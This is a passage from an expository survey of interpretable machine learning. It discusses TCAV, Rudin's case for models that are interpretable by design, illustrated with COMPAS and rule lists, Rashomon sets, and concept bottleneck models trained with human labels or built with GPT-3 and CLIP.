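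At level 1, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, so the score was a plausible clue to a known error. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at level 1. TCAV offers no direct way to do this, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether such a change would reduce the errors.

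### A concept can be present without being used

Researchers often look for a concept in a layer by training a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. Koh and colleagues later compared concept bottleneck models with such probes, and researchers now use probes widely on language models. The main objection to probes is that a successful one shows only that the activations contain information about the concept, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe may be able to predict "grass" from the activations of a network that recognises cows, even if the later layers ignore grass.

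The first stage of TCAV is a probe of this kind, so the objection applies to the vector *v* on its own. Kim and colleagues addressed it by taking the derivative of the class score along *v*. If the later layers ignore the "grass" direction, moving the activations along it leaves the cow score unchanged, and S is zero. The repeated tests then remove directions whose effect is inconsistent. TCAV therefore measures how sensitive the class score is to the direction, which a probe's accuracy doesn't, and the caption experiment suggests that this measurement can be right.

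The derivative shows that the network responds to a direction, but we name that direction after the example pictures. The classifier uses whatever separates these pictures from the random ones. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits and ties. Similarly, if most of the "striped" examples are animals on grassland, the vector may partly point towards grassland. The zebra score could then rise along the vector even if the network did not use stripes.

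## The argument for models that are interpretable by design

Doubts about what a TCAV vector represents are one example of a wider problem with explaining networks after they are trained. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should avoid such explanations and use models that people can read directly. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or is a trade secret.

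### What "interpretable" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on what it meant, and distinguished several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with obscure inputs is not decomposable, so Lipton denied that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

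Lipton thought people ask for interpretability when test accuracy leaves out something they care about. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was right, because doctors treated these patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the care that was protecting them.

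In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called this kind of gap "incompleteness" and asked how to test whether a model's explanations help to expose it. The most direct test has experts use the explanations in their real work, for example to see whether doctors make better diagnoses. An easier one gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation. The easiest replaces people with a measure such as the number of rules, and it makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the measure matters to people. Much of the evidence for Rudin's argument is of this kind, since it compares the accuracy of models whose form researchers already assume is readable.

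### Why a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the original. If the second model matched the original exactly, no one would need the original. So as long as people still need the original, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user may not know which 10% it gets wrong.

An explanation model that matches all of the original model's predictions can still be wrong about how the original makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score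 and found that its relationship with age appeared to be nonlinear, whereas ProPublica had assumed a linear one. Once they accounted for this, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't use it. Because the formula is secret, they couldn't determine what COMPAS actually uses.

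This premise applies better to some concept methods than others. It fits EZPC, which imitates CLIP's predictions and sometimes chooses a different class. TCAV doesn't imitate the network's predictions, so it can be right without replacing the network. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much still applies to TCAV. A saliency map can highlight the same pixels for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and similarly, a high TCAV score for stripes doesn't show how the network combines stripes with everything else.

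### Three rules against 130 factors

Many researchers assumed that readable models must be less accurate. Rudin called this a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns, and used COMPAS as the main counterexample. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had developed an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

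error + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value. For records from Broward County in Florida, it typically produced this list:

1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
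3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues split the records of 6,907 people into ten parts and tested their rule lists on each part after training on the other nine. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as predicting a new charge. This difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten parts. COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors, so if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

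Neither method was very accurate. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Both methods also wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues said that people can debate fairness more easily when they can see the rules, but they didn't say that their own rules were fair.

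COMPAS is also an odd test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm, and that it might be quite readable if its owner published it. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore a good argument against paying for a secret score, but a weaker one against complex models in general. The rule lists also did about as well as several other learning algorithms on the same data, which supports the broader argument.

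Rudin also cited a 2018 credit-scoring competition and a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The competition's organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize. In the grid project, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, then finding and correcting errors in the data.

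### The Rashomon set

Rudin also gave a mathematical reason to expect readable models to be accurate. It relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. As *Can we Agree?* (2023) recounts, the name comes from a Kurosawa film that shows one crime from four perspectives, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into statistics in 2001. If F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

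R = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain why a large set of similarly accurate models should contain a simple one. Suppose the set includes every model within some distance r of a complicated model g, and every complicated model has a simple model within distance r. Then the simple model near g must also be in the set. The set's size is difficult to measure, so they suggest a rule of thumb that it is probably large if very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data.

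*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the world. This explanation fits the prediction of future arrests, which depend on many things that no database records. Recognizing a zebra in a photograph involves much less noise, so there is less reason to expect that a simple model will do it well.

The second assumption is also doubtful for images. A short list of rules about single pixels can't come close to the accuracy of a good image classifier, and a mathematically simple function may still mean nothing to a person. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's work, points out that large neural networks often predict well by using shortcuts that people can't see or wouldn't rely on. A large Rashomon set can contain many such models, and accuracy on the usual test won't distinguish them from the rest.

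### Finding columns for images

The rule list is readable because variables such as "age" and "prior offences" already mean something to people. An image has no such variables, as Rudin acknowledged, so a readable image classifier has to use something else. Rudin's example was a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to classify it. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

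Named concepts are another candidate. Detectors can turn a photograph into a row with columns such as "striped" and "hooved", and a short list of rules or a linear model can take that row as input.

Rudin and colleagues took up this idea in their 2021 paper, which sets out ten open problems, from building better decision trees to making reinforcement learning interpretable. Networks with concept-aligned units come under the fifth, "disentanglement". The aim is for all of a layer's information about a concept to pass through a single unit:

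Signal(concept, unit) = Signal(concept, layer)

Keeping each concept's information in its own unit is a stricter requirement than predicting concepts accurately. A "lamp" unit may detect lamps perfectly while the "bed" unit also carries information about lamps, because the two often appear together. Concept whitening comes closer to this separation by removing correlations between the chosen concepts and giving each its own axis. But the layer's other units can still carry whatever the concepts miss, so part of the layer remains unexplained.

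Like Marcos and colleagues, Rudin and colleagues worried that *f*, the step from concepts to label, was either another black box or a linear layer that might be too simple. They suggested neural versions of decision trees and additive models as possible compromises.

Even when *f* is readable, the detectors, *g*, are still a deep network. In Lipton's terms, *f* may be simulatable, but it is decomposable only if each score means what its name suggests. The network that compares bird parts has the same weakness, because a deep network decides what counts as similar. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and both designs are only partially interpretable. They are easier to inspect than an ordinary network but, unlike the three rules, are not fully interpretable.

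### Objections from practice

Even rules that people can read may need explaining. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, define the reason for a prediction as a smallest set of facts that guarantees it, and show that people who read a decision tree or rule list from top to bottom often include facts they don't need. In the list for Broward County, for example, a reader checking the prediction for a 30-year-old with five prior offences finds that two rules about age don't apply before reaching the third rule, which does. But anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction, so age is irrelevant. They still see a good case for using such models, because a computer can usually find these smallest sets quickly.

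A more practical objection is that a good interpretable model may not exist. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that such models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had already written that none of the high-stakes problems in a long career had required a black box, but admitted that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. Rudin's proposed rule for high-stakes decisions would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

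Banning future black boxes doesn't help someone checking a model that a hospital already uses, who has to rely on post-hoc tools such as TCAV. Even an imperfect tool can find a serious error. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition, and accepts that an explanation of the black box would have been enough to reveal this. Under the first premise, people can't rely on such an explanation as proof that a model is sound, but they can still use it to look for faults.

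### Ten concept models with the same accuracy

Until recently, researchers could compute Rashomon sets only for simple models of tabular data. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for images, using networks that compare parts of pictures. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then introduced a similar method for concept bottleneck models in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*.

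Feng and colleagues trained ten models at once. The models shared one large, fixed network, and each had its own small set of adjustments, concept detectors and final linear layer. Training reduced the errors of the worst model while penalising the models for giving similar concept scores to the same picture. A model counted as part of the Rashomon set if its combined error on tasks and concepts was within 0.03 of a reference model's, or roughly 1.5 percentage points on each.

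To see how much the models' reasoning differed, they listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the distinct concepts across all the lists. The count would be 10 if every model relied on the same ten concepts.

| Dataset | Ten models trained separately | Ten models trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 43 | 59 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51 | 63 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 36 | 61 |
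| Skin lesions | 36 | 57 |

Even ordinary retraining from different random starting points produced models that relied on quite different concepts. Among the models deliberately trained to differ, one relied mainly on what beavers lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied more on their small size and chewing teeth. Both identified beavers and these concepts correctly. An attribute table usually contains far more information than is needed to identify an animal, so it isn't surprising that many subsets of attributes work.

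The models may differ partly in how strongly they score concepts rather than in which concepts they detect. Suppose two concepts are present and any score above zero means "yes". One model gives them scores of 5 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 5. Both models detect both concepts, but their similarity is only 0.04 on the measure that Feng and colleagues used, which runs from −1 to 1. Feng and colleagues argue that the differences go deeper, because each model has its own adjustments inside the shared network, and they found the most variation in the network's later layers.

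The practical attraction of having several models is that a user who distrusts one that gives "jungle" a large role in recognising deer can switch to one that doesn't, without retraining. In a test on photographs of faces, ten models recognised wavy hair with similar accuracy, but the difference between how often they recognised it in younger and older people ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Disagreement between models can also be a sign that a picture is ambiguous and that an expert should check a concept.

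Having many good models to choose from also makes it easy to pick one because its reasons sound good. Feng and colleagues warn about this and recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance, applying them to separate data, and reporting all the models along with the chosen one. Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But experts can't tell by comparing the weights of ten models whether a "chewing teeth" detector responds to teeth.

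## Concept bottleneck models, 2020

A concept bottleneck model describes an image with named features, the kind of input Rudin's readable models need. Koh and colleagues wanted such a model partly for its readability, but also so that people could question and correct it. For example, a radiologist might ask whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from pixels, so it has no "bone spur" value for the radiologist to change. Koh and colleagues proposed to "revisit the classic idea" of predicting concepts first and then predicting the label from those concepts alone.

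The radiologist's question is about the model, not the patient. Swelling, for example, may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, so reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the joint. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling value can improve the prediction.

### Converting an ordinary network

To convert a neural network into a concept bottleneck model, the developer resizes one layer to *k* units, one for each concept, and adds a concept loss that penalises differences between each unit's output and its concept label. The layers up to and including the resized one become the concept predictor *g*, and the layers after it become the label predictor *f*. Each training example needs concept labels as well as a class label, but new inputs need neither.

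Koh and colleagues started from standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet. *f* was a small three-layer network for the knees and a single linear layer for the birds, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the concept scores.

They compared three ways to train the two parts. Here L_Y is the loss on the label and L_C is the total loss on the concepts:

| Training | *g* minimises | *f* minimises |
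|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), after *g* is fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, together with *g* |

If *g* misses half of all bone spurs, independent training makes *f* give too much weight to a prediction of "no bone spur", because *f* learns from the true concept labels. With sequential training, *f* learns from the output of *g*, including its mistakes, and can give that prediction less weight. Joint training also lets *g* adapt to *f*, so the "bone spur" score can become a less accurate measure of bone spurs if this improves the prediction of the grade. The weight λ limits this effect. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

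These trade-offs are still part of the standard account. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as the compromise, because *f* can adjust to the errors of *g* while the label does not influence the concepts.

### Accuracy on knees and birds

The knee data contain 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one time. The task was to predict a radiologist's arthritis grade on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues began with 18 clinical concepts and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, because the models couldn't learn them from so few examples. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee. Radiologists had recorded the signs other than narrowing only for people who had arthritis in at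 least one knee at some point in the study. For everyone else, the researchers assumed that these other signs were absent.

For the birds, "Concept Bottleneck Models" kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. The table gives the errors on new images. For knee grades and knee concepts, the error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true values. For birds, it is the share of wrong answers.

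| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Standard network with a concept loss | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

Koh and colleagues described the bottleneck models as comparable to standard networks. This is fair for the knee results, where sequential and joint training did slightly better than the standard network. But on the bird task, joint training produced about 14% more errors than the standard network, and independent training 37% more.

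The last row of the table helps separate the effect of the concept labels from the effect of the bottleneck. This network was trained on the same concept labels as the bottleneck models, which the standard network didn't have, but it predicted concepts only as a side task, and its final prediction didn't have to pass through them. On the knees its error was close to the joint model's, so much of the improvement over the standard network may come from the concept labels. On the birds it had the lowest error of all, so the concept labels helped there too, but forcing the decision through 112 concepts increased the error by more than the labels reduced it.

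Later researchers mostly used the bird dataset. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used it and only six used the knee X-rays.

### Fewer images, but more labels

On the knee X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data, or 5,300 images, performed as well as a standard network trained on all of it. The sequential model needed fewer X-rays but more labels. With ten concepts and a grade for each image, it used nearly 59,000 labels, compared with about 21,000 grades in the full set. Koh and colleagues argued that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure and a doctor already examining the image can add a few notes with little extra work. The bottleneck models showed no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird images.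 The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce, while the other two bottleneck models were less accurate at every training set size.

A simplified mathematical case suggests when concepts should help. Suppose that the concepts are a linear function of *d* input numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and that the label is a linear function of the *k* concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Excess error is the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With a very large training set,

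excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 9 and σ_C² = 1, the limit is about 0.11, so the bottleneck has at most a ninth of the standard model's excess error. If the two variances are swapped, so that most of the noise is in the concepts, the limit rises to 0.90 and the advantage almost disappears. The calculation also assumes that the label depends on the input only through the listed concepts, which is closer to true for an expert grading scale than for a list of bird attributes.

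Skirzyński and colleagues found a much larger advantage on a task that meets this assumption exactly. The task was to classify pictures of completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Each model could leave doubtful boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. With legible handwriting, a standard bottleneck model classified 80% of the boards and an end-to-end network 3%. The researchers think this is probably because the bottleneck model learns each constraint separately, whereas the end-to-end network has to learn the whole rule at once from 1,000 boards.

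### Comparison with probes

A standard network might already contain the same concepts, and a post-hoc method like TCAV could then find them without changing the training. Koh and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the standard networks. For the knee data they probed several layers and kept the best, and for the bird data they used one late layer. The probes made clearly more errors than the bottleneck models, as the table shows.

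The bird error figures make the difference look smaller than it is, because most attributes are absent from most species and a detector that always predicted "absent" would also have a fairly low error. The F1 score, which ignores correct predictions of absence, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes. On the knees, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the probes. Probes did no better on a self-explaining neural network, a 2018 design meant to learn interpretable features without named concepts.

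These results are a good reason to train with concepts when a developer already knows which ones experts use. They are weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation, because a standard network may predict the grade well without representing every bone spur in a form that a linear probe can detect. A poor probe score would then accurately describe that network.

Koh and colleagues also pointed out that even an accurate probe doesn't let a user change one concept. Many combinations of activations would change the probe's output, and it is unclear which would leave everything else the network has detected unchanged. TCAV's directions have the same problem.

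### Simulated corrections

In the 2020 experiments, a program made the corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated values, simulating an expert who never makes mistakes. For the knees, the program corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had most improved the predicted grades on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

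Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the true values were bound to be informative. The experiment showed that *f* makes good use of them. Most of the corrected values came from a single radiologist, while two or more had read each X-ray for the grade. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could establish this.

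Independent training was slightly worse without corrections, but it gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, because its *f* was trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In a joint model with a small λ of 0.01, the concept scores fitted the true concepts less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the model's error. Corrections also helped less when *f* was linear, even though accuracy beforehand was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this, and concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together don't determine how well a model responds to corrections.

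The procedure for correcting concepts was more complicated for the bird data. In the sequential and joint models, *f* receives each concept as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which become infinite when the probability *p* is 0 or 1. The program therefore entered the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". It corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour units. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups, because it chose them at random. A joint model that passed probabilities to *f* responded better to corrections, but its error without them was higher, at 0.224 compared with 0.199.

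*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing which concepts to correct. Correcting individual bird concepts in random order took 43 corrections to halve the error. Starting with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5 took only 12.

Shin and colleagues also found a fault in the bird procedure. If a part of the bird was hidden, the 2020 program set all of that part's attributes to zero, so a black tern with hidden wings was marked as not having black wings in the input to *f*. They applied this rule to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

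Other later tests relaxed the assumptions of a complete concept list and a perfect expert. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differed in features such as the shape of their feet, so they knew exactly which concepts determined the type. An end-to-end network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model:

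| Concept list | No corrections (%) | All concepts corrected, perfect expert (%) | All concepts corrected, expert right 80% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Missing four of ten foot shapes | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 |

The bottleneck model overtook the end-to-end network when the concept list was complete and the expert made no mistakes. With the less reliable expert, correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot, which gave 88.6%, worked better than replacing all of them. With the incomplete list, the model still did worse than the end-to-end network even after perfect corrections, because the expert couldn't correct concepts that weren't on the list.

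The design has two further weaknesses. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that correcting one concept doesn't update the others, so confirming one sign of arthritis leaves the scores for related signs unchanged. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of joint models can drop partway through a series of corrections, and attributes this to leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts express.

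### Birds on new backgrounds

A network may learn to recognise a species from the place where people usually photograph it. To test whether concepts reduce this problem, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of other places. During training, each species had its own kind of background. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky. For the test, the researchers reassigned the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

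The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential one. The bottleneck models probably did better because species share attributes. If ten species have black wings, the examples of black wings include ten kinds of background, so the background is a less useful clue to the attribute than to the species.

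All the models still did much worse than on the original photographs, and the concept error roughly doubled, to about 7%. The test also favoured concepts, because the researchers had tied the backgrounds to species rather than to attributes. They called it a toy experiment and did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Comparison with direct attribute prediction

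The 2020 model has the same overall form as the direct attribute prediction of Lampert and colleagues, since both predict concepts from the image and the class from the concepts. They differ mainly in where *f* comes from and what the system is for:

| | Direct attribute prediction, 2009 | Concept bottleneck model, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the decision | x → c → y | x → c → y |
| Concept labels | One row per class | One row per species for birds, one set per X-ray for knees |
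| Concept predictor *g* | A separate classifier for each attribute | One deep network for all concepts |
| Label predictor *f* | Attribute table and Bayes' rule | Learned from labelled examples |
| Possible answers | Any class with a row in the table, even without pictures | Classes in the training data |
| Main purpose | Recognising classes without labelled pictures | Inspecting and correcting the concepts |

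For birds, the two versions of *f* are mathematically very close. Let ℓₘ be the log-odds that the detector gives for attribute m. If we take the logarithm of the 2009 product and drop the terms that are the same for every class, we get

score(y) = Σₘ aₘ ℓₘ + b(y)

Here aₘ is the 1 or 0 in the row for class *y*, and b(y) depends on how common the values in that row are. The linear layer in the sequential and joint bird models computes

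score(y) = Σₘ w(y, m) ℓₘ + b(y)

Both formulas add up the log-odds of the attributes. The table fixes the weights at 0 or 1 in the first formula, and training sets them in the second. Learned weights can correct the double counting that led the earlier method to classify a wading zebra as a whale. If "aquatic" and "swims" always occur together, training can give each half the weight. But a species with no training examples has no learned weights, so the model can't predict it.

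Independent training on the birds is even closer to the 2009 method. Because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, *f* learns from only 200 different lists of labels, which together form an attribute table. In principle, a developer could add a row for a new species and retrain *f* without any photographs of it. Koh and colleagues didn't try this, since their aim was ordinary classification.

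A user could also have corrected a concept in the 2009 system by replacing a detector's probability and recalculating the product. But setting "striped" to exactly 1 would give a score of zero to every animal listed in the table as not striped, so one mistaken correction could rule out the right answer. The percentile rule used in the bird task avoids such extreme values.

### Which parts were new

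Koh and colleagues presented the bottleneck as an existing idea. Its earlier versions, they noted, included the face attributes of Kumar and colleagues and the animal attributes of Lampert and colleagues, which end-to-end networks had since surpassed in accuracy. They also cited recent deep networks with concept layers, including the systems for eye disease, image search and street scenes. Their stated contributions were a simple way to convert any end-to-end network into a bottleneck model, a systematic comparison of training methods, and a focus on correcting concepts, which they called "previously-unexplored".

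Bucher and colleagues had already let users edit descriptions, and Losch and colleagues had set concept scores to zero, but those edits showed only that the output depended on the concepts. Koh and colleagues measured how much more accurate a model became as they corrected its concepts, and showed that the gain depended on how the model was trained.

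## Concept layers built with language and vision-language models, 2022–2026

Few datasets have concept labels like those Koh and colleagues used, which helps explain why so much later work kept using the same 200 bird species. From 2022, several groups used large pretrained models to supply the concepts and detect them, much as Menon and Vondrick combined GPT-3's descriptions with CLIP's scores.

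In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They attribute part of this growth to language and vision-language models. They also distinguish two choices that earlier papers often treated as one. Concept semantics covers which concepts a model uses and what they mean, while concept grounding covers how the model detects them in the data. A language model can correctly describe a concept that can't be grounded, such as the sour taste of lemons, which no detector can find in a photograph.

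### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted networks that were already trained, without changing their weights. They needed a vector for each concept and had two ways to get one. With labelled examples, they computed a concept activation vector, as in TCAV, from 50 pictures that show the concept and 50 that don't. Without labels, they used CLIP's vector for the concept's name, which works only when the network to convert is CLIP itself. If z is the network's list of activations for a picture and vᵢ is the vector for concept i, the concept's score is

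ĉᵢ = (z · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, then predicts the class from the concept scores. In one of these models, the class "rose" depended on the concepts "flower", "thorns" and "red". Unlike in TCAV, the prediction depends only on the concept scores, although the vector for "striped" may still partly represent grassland.

The labelled examples used to learn concepts can come from a different dataset than the one used to train the network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used one collection to learn eight signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-whitish veil, then used those signs with a network trained on another collection to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The proportion of cases in which a malignant lesion scored higher than a benign one fell only from 0.963 with the original model to 0.947 with the concept-based one. On a further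 collection it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, a substantial loss, though they described both results as matching the original model.

General-purpose concept lists did worse on everyday objects. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 100 classes, a classifier using 170 such concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary classifier on the same CLIP features. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 527 phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of statements such as "a cat has whiskers".

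They added a residual, a linear layer that runs directly from z to the label, to make up for what the concepts miss. Accuracy reached 69.1%, but the model now has the form (x, c) → y, so evidence can bypass the concepts. In their tests, the residual mostly changed predictions that were wrong. They acknowledged that it could dominate when the concept list is poor.

### Label-free concept bottleneck models

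Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, did without a residual and made the CLIP route work for any image network. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to each other, and phrases that match no training picture well according to CLIP.
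3. Score every training picture against every remaining phrase with CLIP. Train a linear layer on the network's activations so that each unit reproduces the scores for one phrase, and drop the units that fail.
4. Train a sparse final layer on the remaining units, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The method compares a unit's outputs with CLIP's scores for the unit's phrase over all the training pictures. It puts both sets of numbers on a common scale and cubes them before measuring their similarity. Cubing turns a score of 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the pictures that fit the phrase best count most.

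This was the first concept bottleneck model to work on ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network. An ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer reached 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for roughly 1.8 points of the drop in accuracy and the concepts for the other 2.4. Training took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

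On the birds, converting an ordinary network into a concept model lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points in both papers, from 76.7% to 74.3% for the label-free model and from 61.2% to 58.8% for the model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The label-free model's advantage was that it used concepts from GPT-3 and needed no bird annotations.

The check compares each unit with CLIP, so it can't detect CLIP's own mistakes. If CLIP scores any picture of a field highly for "hooves", a unit that copies this error passes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already warned that CLIP was less reliable on specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

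### Choosing among thousands of phrases

GPT-3 can produce far more phrases than a model needs, so *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on choosing among them. Its method, LaBo, prompts GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases and removes the class names. It then selects up to 50 phrases per class that distinguish the class from others without repeating one another.

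To measure how well a phrase c distinguishes classes, LaBo averages its CLIP score over each class's training pictures and converts the averages into shares p that add up to one. The phrase's discriminability is

D(c) = Σ p log p

With two classes, a phrase that fits both equally gets −0.69, and one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gets −0.33. If S is the full set of candidates for a class and C the chosen subset, LaBo looks for the subset with the highest value of

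α Σ_{c∈C} D(c) + β Σ_{s∈S} max_{c∈C} sim(s, c)

The second sum adds up each candidate's similarity to the closest chosen phrase. Once "striped coat" is in the set, adding "coat with stripes" barely raises this sum, but "short legs" may raise it a lot. The algorithm adds phrases one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step. CLIP scores the chosen phrases directly, and a linear layer learns a weight for each phrase in each class, starting with higher weights for the phrases that GPT-3 produced for that class.

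Those starting weights help most when training pictures are scarce. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy with one picture per class, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. The two were about equal with four pictures per class, and LaBo was slightly behind with all the training data, at 85.7% against 87.4%. With all the data, the choice of phrases hardly mattered, since a random selection scored 85.1%.

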